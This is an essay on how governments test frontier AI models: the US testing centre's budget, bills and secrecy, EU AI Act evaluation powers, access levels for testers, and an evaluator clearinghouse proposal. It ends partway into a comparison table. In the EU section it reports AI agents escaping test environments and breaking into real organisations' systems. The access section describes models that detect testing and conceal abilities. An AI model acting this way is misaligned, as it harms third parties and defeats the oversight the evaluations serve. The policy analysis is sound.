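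The government has at times acted forcefully against a model without giving much weight to its own testers. In 2026 it used its legal powers to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, and the centre's head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations seem to have counted for little.

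In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a second voluntary process, in which the centre plays a part. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or pre-clearance of new models.

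### The centre's budget and the bill in Congress

The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings its current budget to about $15 million. Its British counterpart has roughly six times as much, or eight times as much excluding the loan.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced H.R. 9363, a bill to write the centre into law. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he then withdrew that proposal, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes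 the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the authorisation at $20 million.

Both explanations may be true, and the first matters for the question of duty. The bill's main sponsor, the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat all wanted to spend more, but none could work out from the centre's task how much to spend. If the United States has a duty to test frontier models, it is an imperfect duty, and neither $20 million nor $100 million follows from it.

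The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would make the centre harder to abolish, but agreements with developers would stay voluntary and the centre would have no authority to make or enforce rules. Its director would gain a seat in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That access would have been useful during the dispute over Mythos.

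Another clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer gave the centre as a basis for regulating the developer's related activities. This encourages companies to be candid, but it also means that officials could learn of a danger through the centre and be unable to act on that knowledge. The text leaves unclear whether test results count as information from the developer or as the centre's own work, and a company facing regulation would argue that they came from the developer.

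The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, after adding work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the related bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that Obernolte at that point hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and supporters will have to start again, as they have before. In February 2026, four senators introduced a separate bill to establish the centre, and MeriTalk reports that a version of it had already cleared a Senate committee in 2024.

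*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. This need not hurt the centre, which has support in both parties, but Obernolte will be in the minority.

### Lost leaders and unpublished reports

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became head of the centre. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Fall took over but resigned within months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director.

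In May the Commerce Department took down its public notice of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Trump's order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over evaluation. The centre continued to test models, but outsiders no longer saw the results.

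The administration finished its framework for voluntary testing by the start of August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results, or even say whether a company took part. The public knows OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it.

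In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the government had asked people at the centre to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre was still publishing nothing.

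Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff will alter or bury findings to please the industry. Its defenders expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because decision-makers pay more attention to testers who work close to them, but outsiders then have less reason to trust those testers when they call a model safe.

### Why a government needs to know first

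The public goods argument for funding safety research depends on companies doing too little of it. Governments need to understand AI, which gives them a separate reason to pay for testing, even if companies test their own models thoroughly.

When a developer is about to release a powerful model, a government can restrict it, warn hospitals and power companies about it, buy it for its own departments or leave it alone. Leaving it alone is also a decision, so the government cannot avoid making one. To decide well, it has to know what risks the model would create for its people. The developer knows much about those risks, but it earns money from the release and lacks the classified information that some tests require. The government therefore needs its own way of finding out. On this argument, testing is part of governing, like keeping a census, and a government that funds none of it is neglecting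 its job.

People on both sides of the debate about regulation can accept the argument. A minister who thinks the fears are exaggerated still needs evidence to justify leaving companies alone.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much test results can be worth, and how much that depends on what a government can do with them. Suppose that 2% of new frontier models could help someone carry out a devastating attack, that releasing such a model would do $50 billion of damage on average, and that delaying a harmless model would cost $2 billion in lost benefits. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

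| Policy | Expected loss per model, $ million |
|---|---|
| Release every model untested | 1,000 |
| Delay every model | 1,960 |
| Test, and delay the models that fail | 298 |
| Test, but only warn people about the models that fail | 840 |

The last row assumes that warnings cost nothing and reduce the damage by a fifth. Testing then saves $160 million per model compared with releasing everything untested. If the government can also delay a model, testing saves $702 million. If officials ignore the results, the money spent on testing is wasted.

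The argument from the need to know implies, as a rough standard, that a government should be able to test each frontier model early enough for the results to affect the government's actions. It is unclear whether a budget of $10 million is enough for that, because several companies release new models every few months. The argument does not show that testing AI is more urgent than tracking epidemics or foreign armies, which governments also need to understand.

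It also does not require the government to use its own employees. Officials could order companies to report what they know, or hire outside testers. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants compulsory reviews, argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The lack of clearances is a practical obstacle, since the government could clear more people.

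### Building capacity before regulating

Advocates of "radical optionality" go further. They want governments to spend heavily now on the ability to act later, by hiring experts, developing tests and gathering information, and to put off most decisions about what to restrict. They argue that nobody knows how dangerous AI will become, or how soon. Strict rules written today might burden harmless products and miss the real danger, while a government that waits for proof may have no expert staff, working tests or legal means to respond. "Radical" refers to the scale of the spending. In their view, a government should pay for options it may never use, much as it pays for an army in peacetime.

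Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% will disagree about banning a model, but both could support a better testing centre. Testing also wastes less than the alternatives if AI turns out to be safe. A government that spent $100 million a year on it would have lost that money, while one that halted development would have lost far more.

It has several problems, though. An option is worth something only if somebody is willing to use it, and politicians can point to a new testing body as a reason to put off rules indefinitely. Some options also expire. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law cannot wait for clear evidence of a danger that develops in six months, and once a company has published a model's parameters, no government can recall them. An administration could also abuse expanded powers to gather information, for example by using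 them against a developer it disliked.

The export controls on Mythos and Fable provide evidence both for and against the argument for optionality. The administration had favoured a hands-off policy and then intervened abruptly, roughly as advocates of optionality would expect of a government that had not prepared. Yet the centre had capable staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and it had apparently tested the technology in time. It lacked influence over the decision, so more funding would have paid for better tests but might not have changed the outcome.

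### Promoting AI and blocking state laws

A stronger claim is that the US government owes more than other governments because of its own actions. It promotes AI in pursuit of global dominance and has tried to stop states from regulating it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also describes an attempted ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

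Promoting AI and blocking state laws would create responsibility in different ways. Promotion adds to the risk, and people who add to a risk for their own benefit usually have some duty to reduce it. The size of that duty depends on how much difference they make. A president who only praises AI companies adds very little to the risk, while one who clears the way for data centres and holds back regulation adds more. Officials can reply that these companies, or Chinese ones, would have built the models anyway. This reply reduces the government's share of the responsibility, but it is hard to reconcile with the administration's belief that its policies keep America ahead.

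Blocking state laws takes away protection people would otherwise have had. Suppose a town bans a volunteer lifeguard patrol because it wants a single set of rules for its beaches, and then posts no lifeguards of its own. Even if the town had no duty to provide lifeguards before the ban, it seems to have one afterwards, because its decision left swimmers less safe. Similarly, under American tort law, someone who intentionally prevents another person from giving necessary aid can be liable for the resulting harm.

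The example also indicates that the town owes at least the protection the patrol would have provided. Applied to AI, this standard weakens the case for federal spending. Saxena reports that the June draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have moved the regulation of frontier safety in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to Trahan's office. If those state laws work by imposing duties on developers, Congress could replace the lost protection by imposing similar duties itself. Pre-emption would then create an obligation, but Congress could meet most of it with rules and would need to spend money mainly on enforcing them.

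Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has used similar reasoning. He accepts that federal rules may displace state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His condition concerns the quality of the federal rules rather than the size of a testing budget.

The June draft, which Obernolte and Trahan called the Great American AI Act, would have pre-empted many state laws for three years and authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre. Its sponsors later put the centre in one bill, with $20 million, and pre-emption in another, the FRONTIER Act. Congress could therefore pass pre-emption without the funding. The FRONTIER Act would still set federal rules in place of the state laws, requiring developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review.

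Trahan has since proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws weaker than its own requirements. States with stronger laws would keep them, and people in other states would gain protection. If Congress passes that version, the argument from pre-emption will largely disappear. The argument is also weak now, because Congress has not yet passed a general pre-emption of state AI laws, and under the executive order the federal government can only challenge those laws in court or withhold money.

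The tech industry's figures lend some support to the idea that the federal government should pay for testing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, but if it is even roughly right, a government that blocked state laws could easily afford $100 million a year for testing. Being able to afford testing does not oblige the government to fund it, though, and people could fairly ask for the money to go to workers whom AI displaces.

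### Whether voluntary testing is enough

Supporters of the present arrangement can point out that the largest American developers cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, and Altman called the government's review of Astra "productive". Companies benefit from taking part because they get free expertise in subjects such as nuclear weapons and can tell customers that the government examined their product. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, whoever ran it.

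These incentives are weakest when testing is most needed. A developer that suspects a serious problem, or is racing a competitor to release, has good reason to skip the test or give testers less access. Newer companies may be left out. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted in August that companies not invited to the government's briefing might have to decide whether to join a process without having seen a description of it.

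Private auditors may fill some of the gap. In September leading companies signed an accord with Trump, who described it as morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent board overseeing the audits should meet by 31 January 2027. If the auditors are good, the government will have less testing to do. But a company can restrict what its auditors see or stop using them, and their findings will help officials only if the company shares them.

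Gottheimer's bill, introduced in November, would make testing compulsory by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, access to certain models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days to examine a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer could generally release it only after following the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore let untested models through, so Congress would have a much stronger obligation to fund the testers than under a voluntary system.

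### Whether the government can hire testers

In July Kratsios told a House committee that the people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted to recruit them for limited "tours of duty" and agreed that this would take more resources.

The government seems able to hire some competent testers, so the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible does not rule out a duty to employ them. Transformer describes the centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so some experts evidently accept lower pay for interesting or useful work. Congress also makes hiring harder than it has to be. H.R. 9363 would let the centre pay some technical experts up to the vice president's salary, but would limit their number to 15. Obernolte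 proposed lifting the limit and withdrew that amendment too.

More money would not solve every recruitment problem. A researcher deciding whether to leave a company for a government job would notice that Burns lasted four days and that the centre may no longer publish its work. Protecting staff from political dismissal and letting them publish would cost almost nothing, and might help recruitment as much as higher salaries.

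### Tests that the public never sees

An agreement with the centre gives the government access to a model, but it does not allow university researchers to examine the model or, since June 2026, to read what the government found. Test results are a public good only if the tester releases them, so the public goods argument now gives the centre's work little support.

The argument from the need to know still supports the testing, but it does not require publication. It holds that a government should find out about dangers so that it can make decisions, and secret tests can serve that purpose. A duty to publish needs a different basis, such as voters' right to judge whether their government is protecting them. Voters cannot judge this without knowing which models the government tested, what standards it used and whether anyone acted on the results.

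Publishing a report that described exactly how to get a model to design a pathogen would be dangerous, and companies would share less if rivals could read about their unreleased products. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts the first reason for secrecy but argues that it justifies withholding specific details, not the whole process. The government could safely publish its definition of a covered model and the criteria it applies. When it reveals neither, people may suspect that companies were approved or got into trouble because of their relationships with the White House.

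H.R. 9363 would not fix this, because it would let the centre's director publish evaluations but not require it, and would bar the release of any information from a developer without the developer's consent. An administration could therefore impose the same silence as in June, and a company might be able to block parts of a critical report. Congress could instead require the centre to publish a short notice after each test, giving the model's name, the kinds of danger examined and whether the developer had fixed any serious problems before release.

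The federal government already does much more than this for cars. The Associated Press compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Buyers can use a bad crash test result to avoid a car, even if the manufacturer ignores the result. When the AI testing centre finds a serious flaw, the public has to rely on the company to fix it or on officials to act, and cannot check whether either has happened.

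## Testing by legal power: the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission test a general-purpose AI model even if the developer objects. The Commission, the EU's executive, exercises this power through a department called the AI Office. American testers can examine only what companies volunteer, which partly excuses them when they miss something. The Commission doesn't have that excuse, which raises the question of whether it owes anyone a duty to use its power.

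### How the Commission gets access

The European Commission usually starts by requesting a developer's technical documents and test results, which Article 91 of the Act lets it demand. *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The office can do this to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the documents were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, whether or not the documents were insufficient.

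A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing. It can cover an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, or other technical means, including source code. A tester could learn little from source code without the model's parameters, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes clear that the Commission can demand those too. The Commission can also demand access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can order the developer to switch off logs of the testers' activity, because they might reveal what the Commission suspects.

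The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. Some may come from the scientific panel, a group of 60 experts that advises the AI Office under Article 68. The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, or at least 31 members. *Article 90* does not require the Commission to act on an alert.

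Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, whether or not its model is dangerous. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If an evaluation finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. The Commission's tests could therefore have more effect than those of the American centre, which cannot delay a release.

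### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' obligations. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Omnibus did not postpone the powers over models, and the official text of Article 92 shows no amendment.

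The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The Commission then asked about models that had escaped from tests. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a similar failure at Anthropic, where three Claude models broke into real organisations' systems because someone had misconfigured the test environments and left them connected to the internet. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had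 happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

Requests for information will miss some dangers because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. An evaluation could catch some of these, for example by showing whether a model tends to break out of a test environment, but the Commission would need the developer's logs to find out what a model did last July.

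On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" so far. The Commission had therefore not yet used Article 92 to test either company's models.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the exemption applies to them, while a Commission official argues that the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission could struggle to compel access to a model before its release. The American centre already tests some unreleased models with their developers' permission.

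### Outside testing under the Code of Practice

Virkkunen has described the use of outside experts as an obligation under the Act, but the Act itself is looser. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a firmer commitment to using outside experts. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed.

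The code's chapter on severe risks, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits developers to outside testing before and after release. Before release, qualified independent evaluators must test the model, with adequate access, information, computing power and time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Testers have often had less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, a private evaluator, had under a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

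After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing, before or after release, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or that was on the market before the code. The developer makes this comparison itself, using benchmark scores and its own analysis of what could go wrong. It can also skip the test before release if it searched early for a qualified tester, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model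 is safe enough.

The exception for developers who search for an evaluator and fail to find one gives governments a reason to pay to train evaluators. If only three groups can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and five developers release models in the same month, some can truthfully report that nobody was available. If more groups could do this testing competently, fewer developers could use the exception.

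An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected that a draft of the code went far beyond existing practice by expecting "non-restrictive" access for evaluators. The final version instead provides for "adequate" access, which leaves room for developers and the AI Office to disagree about what is adequate.

### Why "may" matters

Under Article 92, the AI Office "may" evaluate a model. This legal power lets the Commission impose a duty on a developer by requesting access, but it does not imply that the Commission has a duty to make the request. It also gives university researchers no right to inspect the model, since outsiders can take part only if the Commission appoints them.

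A member of the public would struggle to get the Commission to act if they believed it was ignoring a dangerous model. The AI Office has an online complaints tool, but the tool does not accept complaints about the obligations of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build products on another company's model can make such complaints under Article 89, so a firm that sells a medical chatbot could complain but its patients could not. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them.

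A lawsuit is also unlikely to force the Commission to act. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows lawsuits against EU institutions for failure to act, but the claimant must show that the institution had a duty to act, and the word "may" suggests that the Commission has none. Private claimants must also show that the missing decision concerned them. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a banana trader wanted the Commission to take France to court over its import rules. The Court of Justice rejected the claim because the Commission had discretion over whether to start such a case.

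Competition law gives complainants stronger rights. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), the EU's lower court held that the Commission need not investigate every complaint, but must examine each one carefully and give reasons for rejecting it. A company that complained under Article 89 might persuade a court to take the same approach to the AI Act, but the Commission could still decline to carry out an evaluation if it gave reasons. EU residents can also complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the Commission but cannot give it orders.

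The moral case for a duty is stronger than the legal one. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so if it leaves a model untested, a French or Polish regulator cannot use the Act to compel access instead. By reserving enforcement for one body, the EU has taken on a responsibility to see that the testing is done.

The Commission can fairly say that it needs discretion, because if it had to evaluate every model, its testers would spend time on minor updates that they needed for dangerous models. But that would not excuse never testing anything. The duty is most plausibly an imperfect one, to test the models that most need it and to have defensible reasons for not testing the others. A lack of evidence that a model is dangerous would be a defensible reason. Fear of the US president, who has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies,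 would be a worse one, although governments do have to consider the cost of a trade dispute.

The Commission also needs enough staff to test the models it chooses. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Suppose that ten developers each release three models a year. The code specifies four risks for every model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. If three people each spend 20 working days on each risk, one model takes 240 person-days and all thirty take 7,200. At 220 working days a year per person, that would fully occupy about 33 of the unit's staff, leaving three for other work.

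Outside experts could take over some of the work, and the Commission could test fewer models. Even so, the experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The Act sets no staffing level, but a duty to use the power sensibly implies a duty to pay for enough staff to do so. That duty is a firmer basis for public spending than the general claim that safety research is a public good, because the EU has already accepted the task and excluded other regulators from it.

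### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives outside researchers something much closer to a right of access. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants a platform's internal data applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. The research must concern risks to EU society or the platform's efforts to reduce them. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can protect it, and promise to publish the results free of charge.

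The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. If the researcher meets the conditions, the coordinator "shall" approve the application and order the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change because it does not have the data or because handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for a change, it must propose another way to meet the request.

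This route opened only in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Article 40 also covers publicly visible platform data, such as posts, and this simpler provision has been in use for longer. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Democracy Reporting International, a research group, sued X in Berlin over data on the German election of February 2025. Platforms can therefore face fines for shutting researchers out, but a study of an election is of limited use if the data arrive after the vote.

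The EU could copy this procedure for AI models. Researchers would apply to the AI Office, which would have to approve anyone who met the conditions. A developer could object only by proposing a safer form of access. At present, researchers can study only part of how AI is used on a platform. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexual images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security. Researchers could use Article 40 to study how such images spread on X, but not to inspect the Grok model.

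Models would be harder to share than platform data, though. A researcher can analyse records on an ordinary secure computer, but a frontier model needs expensive chips that somebody has to pay for. The most informative tests often use a version without safeguards, which could help an attacker. Developers also replace models quickly, so a researcher whose application took six months might end up studying an outdated one. Approving researchers in advance would shorten the delay. The Commission can already keep a standing list of experts for its own evaluations, and it could do the same for independent studies.

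### What each level of access can establish

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can only send a model questions will miss too much. Charnock and colleagues have since sorted access into three levels and matched them to the code's different standards of "appropriate" access.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can establish |
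|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | That a dangerous ability exists, if a request happens to bring it out |
| Deeper technical access ("grey-box") | Also see the probabilities of possible answers and some internal signals | How likely a particular dangerous answer is, even if it is rare |
| Inspection of internals ("white-box") | Also examine the whole model and retrain a copy | Whether retraining removes the safeguards or brings out hidden abilities |

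Suppose a model gives out a particular toxin recipe once in every 10,000 requests. A tester who sends the request 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the recipe, but if a million users send it, about 100 of them will get the recipe. A tester who can read the probability of each successive word can calculate how likely that recipe is without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers the tester thinks to check.

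Access to a model's internals helps most when the model doesn't show what it can do, either because its developer trained it to refuse or because it detects that it is being tested. A tester can retrain a copy to cooperate and check whether the model already had the ability. If the ability doesn't appear, the model may still have it, because better retraining might have brought it out, so no level of access can prove that a model is safe.

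Testers also need time and background information. A tester with full access for three days may learn less than one who can only send queries but has a month and knows how the developer trained the model.

### Trade secrets, theft and competent testers

Deeper access exposes the developer to more risk. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can use a model's probabilities to infer details of its design, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. The Commission's rules require its experts to keep business secrets confidential and maintain proper security, and a developer can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or skill. These protections make compulsory access easier to justify, but they also mean that the public may never see what an evaluation found, whereas researchers who get access to data under the Digital Services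 Act must publish their results.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that testers need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks, and examines how to make such testing secure. Theft of a model's parameters would be worse than a leaked trade secret, because a thief could strip out the safeguards. Testers can avoid taking a copy by working at the developer's offices, or through an interface that lets them run deeper analyses without handling the parameters.

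Security can conflict with independence, however. Charnock and colleagues recommend logging who connects to a developer's servers and what they do there, but the Commission can order a developer to turn off this logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests. Both aims are reasonable, and the Commission could serve both by keeping the logs itself and releasing them only if it suspected a leak.

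The risk of theft is also a reason to ask for no more access than a test needs, and the Commission's rules require the access to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that queries might be enough for a minor update, while inspecting the internals might be appropriate for a model that is far more capable than its predecessors, or one whose release depends on the result. On this view, a developer could reasonably resist a demand for the parameters of a slightly improved chatbot, but could not reasonably use the same objection to refuse testers access to its most powerful model.

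Finding good testers may be harder than keeping them from stealing anything. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but these don't automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban on experts with such contracts would make the testers more independent but might leave too few of them.

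The AI Office could rely less on outsiders if it hired more specialists. The leaders of the code's safety chapter urged the office to learn from the UK AI Security Institute, which hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering pay that was unusually high for government, recruiting quickly and sending staff to California to meet candidates.

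## Who should pay independent evaluators: a proposed US clearinghouse

In the United States, a developer usually chooses which outsiders may test its models, and sometimes pays them. In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a new federal clearinghouse in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. It would accredit auditing firms and assign them to developers, and developers that opted in would cover the cost through a fee. If this worked, a government could secure independent testing while spending little of its own money, and the case for a duty to fund such testing would be much weaker.

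### Evaluators who need to be invited back

An evaluator that a developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described what evaluators say: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

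Refusing developers' money removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. METR, a non-profit that measures how much work AI agents can do alone, takes no money from the developers it evaluates. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* points out that developers still give METR access to their models and credits to run them. Developers could withdraw that support.

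Developers can also limit what evaluators publish. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication, partly to protect trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions. Days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions that it may challenge in public. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review, which gives SecureBio a reason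 to avoid upsetting the company until then.

Siegel Singh compares the situation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to assess bundles of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, adds that the government had certified those agencies. Accreditation alone would therefore not solve the problem. The more important part of the clearinghouse proposal is that developers could no longer choose their auditors.

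The best evidence that this would help comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund and had other people recheck their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

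The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the central fund contributed. Rechecking would also be harder for AI. Two people can measure the same chimney, but evaluators said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that their results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test.

### One audit from application to report

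This example of how a clearinghouse could work uses invented companies, figures and procedures. Eight developers join and each pay $5 million a year, for a total of $40 million. An auditing firm called Tern applies for accreditation and submits its methods and a list of its staff's qualifications and shareholdings. The clearinghouse accredits Tern to test for cyber risks but not biological ones, because Tern employs no biologists.

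Larch, one of the eight developers, tells the clearinghouse that it plans to release a model in ten weeks. Five accredited firms could run the cyber tests, but two have done consulting work for Larch. The clearinghouse excludes those two and draws Tern's name from the other three. Larch may object if it knows of a conflict of interest, but it cannot pick a replacement.

The clearinghouse pays Tern $2 million regardless of what Tern finds. After six weeks, Tern reports that the model can break into a simulated hospital network with little human help. It sends the report to Larch and the clearinghouse at the same time. Larch adds a safeguard, Tern tests it, and the public gets a version of the report without the attack instructions. Tern has little reason to fear Larch's reaction because its next job will come from the clearinghouse.

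Congress is considering a system that would leave more power with the developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. The developer would choose the organisation, and the Commerce Department would write the conflict-of-interest rules. The bill itself bans payment that depends on the findings, but only for a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans.

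| | Private contract | FRONTIER Act | Clearinghouse in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
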